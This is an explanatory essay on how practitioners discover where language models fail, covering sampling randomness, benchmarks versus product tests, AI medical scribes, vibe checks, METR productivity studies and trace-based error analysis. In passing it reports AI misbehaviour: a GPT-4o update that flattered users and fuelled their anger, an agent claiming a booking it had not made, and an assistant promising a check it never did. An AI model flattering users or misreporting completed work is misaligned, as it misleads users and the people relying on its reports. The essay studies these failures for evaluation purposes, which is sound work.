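# How people who work with language models find out where they fail, and why public criticism often misses it

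## What it means for a language model to fail at a task

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do tools that write software, answer customers or draft a doctor's notes. The models' abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine but still make basic errors of fact and logic. People who build products on the models, or who work with them all day, learn where the models fail in their own line of work by trying things out, reading records of real use, sorting what went wrong and writing tests, but much of what they learn goes unshared.

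### Models, prompts and agents

Developers first pre-train a model by running billions or trillions of examples of text through a neural network, a very large mathematical function, and adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) when its predictions are wrong. They then refine it in post-training with selected examples and with feedback that rewards the outputs they want. After that, the weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so a company that builds on someone else's model has to get the behaviour it needs mostly by changing the model's input.

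A language model's input is the prompt, which contains the user's request and, in most products, a long set of instructions that the product's makers wrote and the user never sees. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes several such prompts for writing medical notes. One lists every heading the note should have, and has instructions to use bullet points and to record in every note whether the patient has drug allergies.

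Many products add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes passages that seem relevant into the prompt. The model can then use facts that were not in its training data, such as a shop's current refund policy. If the search returns last year's policy, the model may summarise it accurately and still give the customer a wrong answer.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs an action, such as a web search or a change to a database. The software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then outputs the next action. This repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. Because each action depends on earlier results, a mistake at one step can spoil all the steps after it.

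A trace is the full record of one such interaction: the inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, intermediate steps and outputs. Traces matter because the last message can mislead. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The test is whether a reservation exists in the database, which someone who sees only the chat window can't check.

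### Why the same input can give different outputs

Run one prompt twice and the two answers may differ. Part of the reason is deliberate. A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token i in its vocabulary it computes a score, z_i. As *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, the usual method turns those scores into probabilities and then draws the next token at random according to them:

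P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the product team can often choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose a model is writing up a consultation in which the patient denied having chest pain, and it has written "Patient reports" so far. In this simplified example, the next word can only be "no", with a score of 3, or "chest", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model correctly writes "no" about 95.3% of the time and wrongly writes "chest" the other 4.7%. The error rate falls to about 0.25% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 18% at a temperature of 2. Someone who tests the tool by running this note ten times at a temperature of 1 has about a 62% chance of seeing no errors, and so will more likely than not conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

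Developers have reasons to keep some randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that varied sampling tends to improve fluency, and even correctness on reasoning tasks. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't correct a model that ranks the wrong token first. Because the model always picks the top-scoring token at that setting, it will make the same mistake every time.

A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives very slightly different scores. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted work in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identified the main cause as batch sizes that vary with server load. These small differences can change the answer when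 the model is already close to undecided between tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several models and types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### From a bad answer to a failure mode

A single bad answer is weak evidence that a model fails at a task. It shows that the error can happen, but not whether it happens once in three runs or once in ten thousand, or whether the kind of task has anything to do with it.

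A failure mode is a recurring, describable way in which a system goes wrong on a task. For example, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Some of the consultations took place by telephone, where a physical examination is impossible, but two of the products still documented one, recording things the patient had said as the doctor's findings. This description specifies both the situation and the error, so anyone with a telephone consultation and the resulting note can check for it.

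Language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce statements with no basis in fact or in the source, but knowing this general limitation gives a product team almost nothing to look for. Asgari and colleagues sorted the 191 hallucinated sentences in their medical notes by type. Eighty-two were fabrications, 56 were negations that contradicted what had come up in the consultation, 33 got the context wrong and 20 invented a causal link. Most of the negations were in the part of the note that sets out the plan for the patient, so a team with these results would know to compare that part with the transcript.

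A system can also cause harm while working exactly as intended. A chatbot that writes a flawless scam letter for a fraudster has not malfunctioned, and an accurate note-writing tool might still put a medical secretary out of work. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malfunctions from malicious use and from the wider effects of mass adoption. Those other harms may well be more serious, but reading traces for errors will not reveal them, and they are not evidence that the model does its task badly.

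A model can fail at a task only by some standard, and for many tasks a standard is hard to set. A summary, for example, must leave things out, so someone has to decide which omissions are errors. Asgari and colleagues counted a missing sentence as an error only if doctors thought it clinically relevant, and as a major one only if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. Such judgements can be inconsistent. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of various details without written rules, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict. Written rules raised their agreement a good deal. In *OmitEHR* (2026), Lin, Welch and colleagues instead took their standard from past practice. They trained a detector on which sentences clinicians had carried over into hospital summaries before language models were widely used.

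### One missing word

In a hypothetical example, a clinic buys a tool for summarising consultations, built on a model that answers 95% of medical licensing questions correctly. A patient tells the doctor, "I get out of breath on the stairs, but no chest pain." The tool's note reads, "Breathless on stairs. Chest pain." The note is fluent and has the right headings, and the doctor signs it. Because it records chest pain that the patient denied, the next clinician to read it suspects a heart problem.

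The 95% is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of tasks for comparing models in general, and running one is called model-level evaluation. The licensing questions test whether a model can pick the right diagnosis from a tidy written case. None of them tests what the clinic needs, which is a note that keeps every "no" from ten minutes of rambling speech. Asgari and colleagues observe that question-and-answer tests of this kind do not assess summarisation.

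A benchmark of clinical summaries might not catch a missing "no", even when the omission is dangerous. A common automatic method compares the words of the model's summary with those of an expert's. If the expert's summary is 200 words long and the model's differs only in lacking "no", 199 of the 200 words match and the model's summary scores 99.5%. A harmless paraphrase would score lower. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who build products that use language models, including a healthcare developer who said that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

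The model may not have caused the error. The speech recognition software could have missed the "no" before the language model received anything. An instruction to be extremely brief could have led the model to leave it out. The screen might show the doctor the finished note without the sentence it came from, so the doctor misses an error that anyone would spot by comparing the two. Product-level evaluation tests the model, the prompt, the retrieval, the interface and the people using it together. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that includes several models, a chat window and web access.

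Asgari and colleagues, from the scribe company Tortus, ran experiments that show how much the rest of the product matters when the model stays the same. They generated notes from 25 primary care consultations under 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked the sentences of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The counts below are for major errors, those that could affect diagnosis or treatment, over 25 notes.

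| Set-up (same model throughout) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
| Structured prompt with revised style rules and an "unknown" option | 1 | 10 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 |

Extracting the facts first made the results much worse, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. A benchmark score for the bare model would have been the same in all three rows. The samples are small, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but a jump from 4 to 25 is unlikely to be due to chance.

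The model was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and its error rates are now history. They are still useful for showing how a rate can sound. Over all 18 set-ups, weak ones included, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained a hallucination. That seems tiny. With about 29 sentences to a note, it comes to roughly two hallucinated sentences in every five notes, and one false negation in every eight. Newer products have not made the problem go away. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, report at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes that the three scribes produced. The largest group concerned allergies and medication, either missing or wrong. (The two studies count different things, so the figures do not show a trend.)

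Public benchmarks are still an easy way to rule out unsuitable models. A model that cannot answer exam questions about heart disease, for example, is a poor candidate for cardiology notes. But a benchmark score cannot replace a test of the product at its own job. Government bodies now give similar advice. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

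### Practitioners and outsiders

Someone could discover that the clinic's tool loses the word "no" only by comparing transcripts with their notes, and they would need enough pairs to see the error recur. They could not find the error from the benchmark table, or from a note alone, where "chest pain" looks ordinary.

A practitioner is someone who builds with language models or uses them daily for real work. The engineer who maintains the clinic's tool and the doctor who corrects its notes every evening are both practitioners. An outsider is someone who judges the models in public without access to a team's tests and records of use. Outsiders can draw on benchmark scores, published studies, screenshots and their own experience, which may be extensive.

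One person can be an insider to one system and an outsider to another. The doctor who knows the note-writing tool well becomes an outsider when she writes a newspaper column about AI in the courts. An engineer who builds legal software is an outsider to a rival's coding agent. The two roles differ in the evidence a person has about the system, not in intelligence or technical training. An outsider can also gain that evidence with some effort, as Fox and colleagues did when they ran commercial scribes on consultations they had chosen and checked the resulting notes.

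How do practitioners get from scattered bad answers to knowledge of a particular failure that others can check? And why does public debate about what language models can and cannot do so often go on without that knowledge?

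## Learning a model's weaknesses by using it every day

Practitioners usually start by trying a model on a few prompts and judging the answers by feel, which they call a vibe check. Van der Maden and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 practitioners they interviewed began this way, though few could describe how they did it. People then learn more from daily use. A doctor who corrects an AI scribe's notes every evening, for example, may learn to double-check every "no" long before anyone runs a test. People who learn this way are often right about what a model gets wrong, but they can be badly mistaken about how often it fails and how much it helps them.

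### How people run a vibe check

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about how they try out models. Nearly all had a technical background and 92% used AI tools every day, so it is unsurprising that 82% had vibe-tested a model. Their answers about how they test are more informative than that figure.

The most common method, which 73% used, is to try tasks from one's own work. This helps because the tester knows what a good answer looks like. A doctor could give a new AI scribe the recording of a consultation she remembers well, and she would notice a missing "no" that a stranger would overlook. But her verdict may not apply to a colleague in another specialty, whose consultations may be very different.

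About 39% keep a small set of personal test prompts. Willison asks new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture stored as written drawing instructions, so a model that outputs only text can produce one. Anyone can see at a glance whether the pedals are in the right place, and he can compare the result with earlier models' drawings. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, he thought its pelican had a good beak but the bicycle was the wrong shape.

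Answers to a famous prompt can end up in a model's training data. The model might then draw excellent pelicans on bicycles but do worse on similar scenes. Tom Gally, whose project Willison described, avoided this by testing nine models on 30 unusual combinations, including an octopus playing a pipe organ and a sloth steering an excavator.

Most people are less systematic. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, only 10% of respondents used a consistent set of prompts each time, and half improvised. If the prompts change with every new model, a model may give a better answer only because the question was easier.

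Side-by-side comparison, which 65% used, means giving two models the same prompt and reading the answers together. It is good at exposing omissions. If one summary mentions a penicillin allergy and the other doesn't, the reader knows to check the transcript, but if both leave it out, the reader can't tell from the comparison that anything is missing.

Some people run the same prompt several times to see whether the answer holds up. Only 39% did this, which is striking given how much answers can vary between runs. Slightly more, 45%, tested the model with deliberately vague or incomplete instructions. A tester might ask an AI scribe to write up a consultation in which the patient first says the left knee hurts and later says the right. A good note would flag the contradiction instead of choosing one knee.

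When judging the answers, 92% of respondents cared about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about fit with the way they work. They thought benchmarks were worst at measuring fit. Most (86%) had at some point found a model much better or worse than they expected from its scores. Still, half of them rated how closely their impressions matched published results as 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. Users' impressions and benchmark scores seem to roughly agree, with some memorable exceptions.

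### Why two people can try the same model and disagree

Many vibe checks end up online as reviews. Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 of them from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, choosing reports that named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective judgement. They used two language models to extract and label the individual tests, then checked the results by hand. (They had picked those two models, they note, by vibe-testing.)

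From the reviews and the survey, they define vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the reply. On the asking side, they list seven things that vary:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- the real-world setting
- the role or audience the prompt specifies
- how much it leaves unsaid
- how tight its constraints are
- whether it comes with reference material

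The judging side has eleven criteria, including correctness, clarity, tone, the mental effort of reading the answer, and how hard the model is to steer.

Two reviewers can disagree about a model without either having found a fault in it. If one calls it a superb teacher and the other calls it a windbag, they may have asked for different things, or they may have received much the same answer and wanted different things from it. A reader can work out which if the reviewers give their full prompts and purposes, but not if they only write "this model feels worse".

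To see how much it matters who is asking, the researchers invented four users, from a beginner on a statistics course to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might phrase them, keeping the underlying task the same. Pairs of models then answered the original and rewritten problems, along with a control version that changed the wording but added nothing about the user. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, that answer won. Otherwise, LLM judges (language models prompted to act as graders) picked the answer that suited the user better.

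The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while the smaller model wrote like a tutor, which a beginner would prefer. Once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 explained more and usually won. So someone who compared the two on textbook problems alone would have recommended the wrong model to a student who mentions that she is a beginner. Two other pairs of models also showed large shifts, and the fourth pair, two sizes of Qwen3, showed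 a weak one.

The LLM judges are the weak point of the experiment. Six graduate students also compared a small sample of the answers. On the original problems, pairs of students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges about 89% of the time. On the rewritten problems, agreement fell to 40% and 50%, no better than chance. The sample had only eight rewritten comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting, so this doesn't prove the judges wrong, but it does mean that the human comparisons don't support the last column of the table.

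The two competing models were also two of the three judges. When the researchers counted only the third judge's votes, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the beginner's rewritten problems, but its share of the advanced developer's fell from 58% to 40%, so only the beginner's result looks fairly solid.

Both models also solved the great majority of the original problems, so the judges were mostly choosing between two correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that preferences depend on who is asking, but much weaker evidence about whether a vibe check can find errors.

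### Why new models have become hard to tell apart

In November 2025, Willison published a post called *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. He had used the model before its release for a large piece of work on one of his own software projects, and it had done most of it well. When his early access ran out before the job was finished, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at much the same pace.

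He concluded that his tasks couldn't show the difference between the models, not that the new one was no better, even though the tasks were real work on a project he knew thoroughly. A few years earlier, a new model could often do something no previous model could, and people could find it by playing with the model for an afternoon. But when two models can both do everything a person asks, that person can only rank them by taste.

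Luck gets in the way as well. Suppose one model fails on 10% of someone's tasks and another on 5%, and the person tries each on 20 tasks. The chance of seeing exactly k failures in n tasks, when each fails with probability p, is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The worse model will show fewer failures than the better one about 17% of the time, and the two will tie about 21% of the time. So even a tester who does everything right has nearly a 40% chance of missing that one model fails twice as often as the other. Most vibe checks involve far fewer than 20 tasks.

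Harder tasks leave room for one model to be visibly better than another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index of model capabilities. So someone with demanding work may be less impressed by a new model than its scores would suggest.

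### The developers who thought they were faster

The best-known evidence that knowledge gained from use can be inaccurate comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large, well-known open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and contributed to it 1,500 times.

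The developers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each job.

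The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. They also adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each job to be. Before starting, the developers predicted an S of −24%. At the end of the study, they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured figure was +19%. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed about 80. In fact they needed 119.

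Outside experts made even less accurate predictions than the developers. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the developers were unusual in knowing their code extremely well, which left the AI less to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were still 22 percentage points too optimistic after weeks of using the tools on their own work.

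They misjudged how AI changed the time a job took, though they could generally tell long jobs from short ones. Their predictions of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for those without.

A user never sees that difference. A developer who finishes a job with AI in two hours doesn't know how long it would have taken without it. She has to guess, and the work may feel quicker than it is. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and less effort could feel like less time.

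### What METR has measured since

The models in that trial are now well over a year old, so the 19% is not a reliable figure for current tools. METR has tried several times to update it.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a difference of zero.

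METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back certain jobs because the coin flip might have forced them to do those jobs without AI. One developer finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without it. The jobs that AI speeds up most were therefore the most likely to be missing, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a job had taken.

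METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The second trial doesn't settle whether developers had become better at judging the effect.

Surveys are easier to run but bring back the original problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. Part of the gap may come from people doing tasks that AI has made quick but that were never very important. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in an hour, even if it adds little to the project.

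Seven people in the survey reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more realistic, though they may have overcorrected.

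Researchers can study records of use without asking people how they feel. METR (2026) also examined 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An LLM judge estimated how long each task would have taken a skilled engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time the person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity was much lower. The method uses a model's guess, instead of the user's, about how long the work would have taken without AI, and the model's guess has yet to be shown to be more accurate.

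The latest attempt drops the no-AI condition. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, all participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone does the same task and nobody has to give up AI, the design avoids the problems that spoiled the second trial. However, it measures only the gain from one model to the next, not how either compares with working without AI.

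### When users noticed before the tests did

Companies have also admitted that informal judgement caught problems their formal measurements missed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

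OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Its automated evaluations had looked good, and in an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version instead of the old one seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had spent time with the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to check their impression against. It released the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

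The testers were right that something was wrong, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy. A vague sense that a model is "off" is hard to act on, especially when the measured results look good.

The people in the A/B test also used the model, but they formed the opposite impression from the experts. Someone who gets one agreeable answer may well prefer it to a more honest one because flattery is pleasant. The experts had long experience with earlier versions and were looking for problems. The episode supports using experienced testers and suggests caution about asking users which answer they like.

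In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic wrote in a postmortem that September that its evaluations had failed to capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A person watching Claude work can notice mistakes that a test can miss if it scores only the final result.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a month of complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. The company traced them to three changes in its products:

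- It had changed how much reasoning Claude Code did by default.
- An optimisation meant to reuse earlier work had dropped some of the model's previous reasoning.
- A change to the hidden instructions, intended to make answers less wordy, had affected their quality.

Customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Users who complained that "Claude" had got worse were right about the decline, but the cause was the software around the model, and they couldn't tell that from a chat window.

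These cases show that users can detect a real decline, but they don't show how often users' complaints are correct. Companies write postmortems about complaints that they trace to a real fault. People also complain after a run of bad luck or after they start giving the model harder work, and few companies publish anything about those complaints. Measuring how reliable complaints are would require counting these false alarms too.

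### Which judgements improve with use

People learn from experience when they find out soon and clearly whether they were right. Some of a model's failures provide this kind of feedback, such as code that crashes, a link that leads nowhere, or a summary that names the wrong patient. After seeing enough of these, a practitioner can describe the error and the situation that triggers it, which together make up most of a failure mode.

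The developers in METR's study had this kind of knowledge even though they were wrong about their speed. They reported that AI did worse in large, complicated projects and missed things that everyone on the project knew but nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues found other evidence that supported these reports, such as a greater slowdown on the tasks the developers knew best. It makes sense to believe the developers about what the AI got wrong, but to measure their time independently.

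Other failures go unnoticed, so users can't learn from them. If the scribe drops a "no" and the doctor doesn't remember the patient saying it, she signs the note with the error in it. She might even trust the tool more after another week without noticing a mistake.

Daily use is also a poor way to learn how often a model fails, because people have to keep track of the successes too, and those are dull and easy to forget. Inexperienced users may judge from a single try. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with no background in AI try to improve a cooking chatbot by rewriting its instructions. Many gave up on an instruction after it failed once, or took a single success as proof that it worked.

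That study's chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which followed instructions far less reliably than today's models. But people can make the same mistake with any model. If an instruction works 80% of the time, one person in five will see it fail on the first try. Those who then drop it get no more evidence, so they can wrongly believe for years that it doesn't work. The same goes for someone who decided long ago that a chatbot can't do a certain task and has never asked again.

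There is little evidence on whether people succeed more often as they gain experience. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over a developer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and developers who had used it before the study were slowed down about as much as the rest. But that is a short period, and the study had few participants and used old tools. In the later survey, METR found that people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may have become more skilled, or people who benefit from AI may keep using it while others stop, or enthusiasm may grow faster than skill. Self-reports can't separate these explanations.

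Practice seems least able to correct people's judgement of whether a model helps them overall. More hours with the model give them more impressions of it, but don't show how the same work would have gone without it. To find out, they have to do some comparable tasks without it, preferably chosen at random. METR found that fewer and fewer people are willing to do that.

When a doctor says that her AI scribe tends to lose negations in the treatment plan, the engineer who maintains it should take her seriously and look for examples. If she says that this happens in one note out of twenty, or that the tool saves her an hour a day, he should treat the number as a guess. He can check the first figure by comparing a few hundred notes with their transcripts and counting those that lost a negation.

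## Error analysis of real conversations and agent runs

The engineer can count lost negations because the doctor told him to look for them. To find errors that nobody has reported, he has to read records of use without a checklist, write down what went wrong, group the notes into failure modes and count them. Practitioners call this error analysis. Its best-known teachers are Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer and consultant, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025), they call it the most important part of evaluation because it shows a team which tests are worth writing. They have a financial interest in this claim because they sell a course on error analysis.

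Many teams start with ready-made scores. Husain's notes from a consulting session, *Evals* (2024), describe a developer who was tracking coherence, fluency and relevance in a text-message service for people who look after elderly parents or disabled children. Husain suggested a spreadsheet of real conversations instead. In one sample entry, the assistant recommended respite care again without mentioning that it had come up the week before, a mistake that a coherent and fluent reply can still contain.

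Husain and Shankar usually demonstrate the method on Nurture Boss, an assistant for companies that manage apartment buildings. It answers enquiries by text, voice and chat, looks up vacant apartments and books tours. The company behind it let them show anonymised traces and the assistant's hidden instructions in public.

### Collecting the traces

The reader starts with about 100 traces. The number isn't special. In *Error analysis to find failure modes*, Strick van Linschoten (2025) recalls that Husain called it a magic number to get his students started. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend picking traces at random at first. Later, the team can add traces more likely to contain problems, such as very long conversations or ones that drew a complaint.

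Random picking also lets the team estimate how common each failure is. Complaints can't do that, because people complain only about what they notice.

A new product has no users and so no traces, but the team can invent requests and run them through the real product. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, did this for Rechat, which makes an assistant for estate agents. He listed four features (such as property search), four scenarios (such as no matching property) and four kinds of client (such as an investor). That gives 64 combinations, and a language model can write a realistic request for each.

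The model should write only the requests, so that the answers contain the product's own mistakes. Someone also has to check that each request creates the intended situation. For instance, a search meant to return no results must return none from the test database.

Test requests that a team invents cover only what the team thought of. Vo (2025), in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows*, quotes a real Nurture Boss customer who opened with "What's up to four month rent?", which a team probably wouldn't have invented.

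### Writing a note on each trace

The next step is open coding. Someone who knows the business reads each trace without a list of categories or a scoring rubric, decides whether the assistant did its job, and writes a sentence or two about anything that seems wrong from the customer's side. In *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to their students' questions, Husain and Shankar warn that people with a rubric can get so absorbed in checking its items that they overlook everything else. Reading traces also changes people's idea of a good answer, an effect called criteria drift, so an early rubric would soon be out of date.

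In one trace, a customer wants a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant searches the database and correctly reports that none are listed. The customer asks to be told when one becomes available, and the assistant replies that it has no specific information. The product exists to win tenants, and here it lost a potential one, though many people would pass the exchange because nothing the assistant said is false. Husain's note on the trace was, "Should have handed off to a human."

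The table shows more Nurture Boss traces from two recorded demonstrations, Lenny's Podcast's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025) and *How to Master AI Evals*. For illustration, the last column matches each trace to one of the categories Husain later settled on.

| What happened | Gist of the note | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| A customer spread each sentence over several text messages, and the assistant answered the fragments | Text messages garble the conversation | Conversational flow |
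| The assistant transferred a call without a word to the customer | Did not confirm the transfer | Human handoff |
| A customer moved a tour to the next day, and the assistant booked a second tour without cancelling the first | Can't reschedule | Tour scheduling |
| A text message arrived full of asterisks and square brackets, meant as bold type and links | Wrong formatting for a text | Output formatting |
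| The assistant promised to check on bathrooms, then did nothing | Said it would check but didn't | Broken promises |
| The assistant offered a virtual tour, which the building doesn't have | Offered a virtual tour | None of these |

Husain and Shankar suggest writing each note so that a new employee could understand it. In the podcast, Husain describes one conversation as "janky", and the two then explain that the word is not enough on its own, because a week later neither a colleague nor a language model could tell from it what had gone wrong.

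The reader usually records only the first failure in a trace, because later ones often follow from it. The assistant took the "four month rent" message for a question about special offers instead of asking what the customer meant, and that mistake shaped the rest of the conversation. Recording each later error separately would count the same misunderstanding several times.

But recording only the first failure in each trace hides some later ones. Suppose 20 traces out of 100 contain a bad handoff, and in eight of them something else went wrong earlier. Someone who follows the rule will count only 12 bad handoffs. The other eight will show up when the team fixes the earlier problems and repeats the exercise. Husain and Shankar let people with enough time note every independent failure, and Husain wrote three notes on the conversation about bathrooms.

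The reader describes what went wrong and leaves the cause for later. This makes reading faster and keeps the reader from skipping faults that lie outside the model. If a shop's assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader notes the missing link even if the assistant has no way to fetch one.

In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain estimates that reading a trace takes about 30 seconds once the reader knows the product, and Strick van Linschoten estimates roughly an hour for 100 traces. Those figures suit short chats, but checking an AI scribe's note against a ten-minute consultation takes much longer. According to *Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on Evals*, a summary of the podcast, Shankar estimates that setting up the whole process, including automated graders, takes three or four days, followed by about half an hour a week.

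### Grouping the notes and counting them

In one demonstration, Husain had notes on about 40 errors from roughly 100 traces. Many of the notes described the same problem in different words. In axial coding, the person reading the traces sorts such notes into failure modes, preferably fewer than ten.

A language model can write a first draft of the categories. When Husain gave Claude his notes, it suggested categories including "capability limitations", "misrepresentation" and "human handoff issues". He kept the idea of handoffs but found "capability limitations" too broad to act on. Shankar tests a category by asking whether someone else could use it to label new traces. She wouldn't know what to do with "temporal issues", for example, but "date formatting error" would be clear.

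Husain rewrote the categories and had a model assign each note to one of them in a spreadsheet. He then repeatedly corrected assignments and reworded notes and categories. Shankar also gives the model the option "none of the above". If a note ends up there, as the one about the virtual tour might, the list may be missing a category.

The next step is to count how often each kind of problem occurs. Conversational flow was the most common problem at Nurture Boss, with 17 cases in the podcast's count, followed by handoffs and rescheduling. Husain reports that these three made up over 60% of all problems found.

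Counts this small are rough. If 17 of 100 random traces have a flow problem, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 11% to 26%. That is precise enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but a category with 17 cases and another with 12 could easily switch order in the next hundred traces.

The most common problem is not always the one to fix first. A failed handoff can lose a customer who might only have been annoyed by a clumsy reply. Husain says that a product manager might reasonably put handoff failures first even though they are less common.

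The assistant was particularly bad at dates. It failed 66% of the time when customers asked for something like a tour in two weeks. The team sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them and worked on the product until its success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain doesn't give the number of test cases, and the figures come from his own client, but such a large rise is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few tests.

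Vo reports that one of the failures occurred because the hidden instructions didn't include the current date, so the assistant couldn't work out what "tomorrow" meant. A customer who saw only the chat might have concluded that language models can't handle dates.

### Why one expert does the reading

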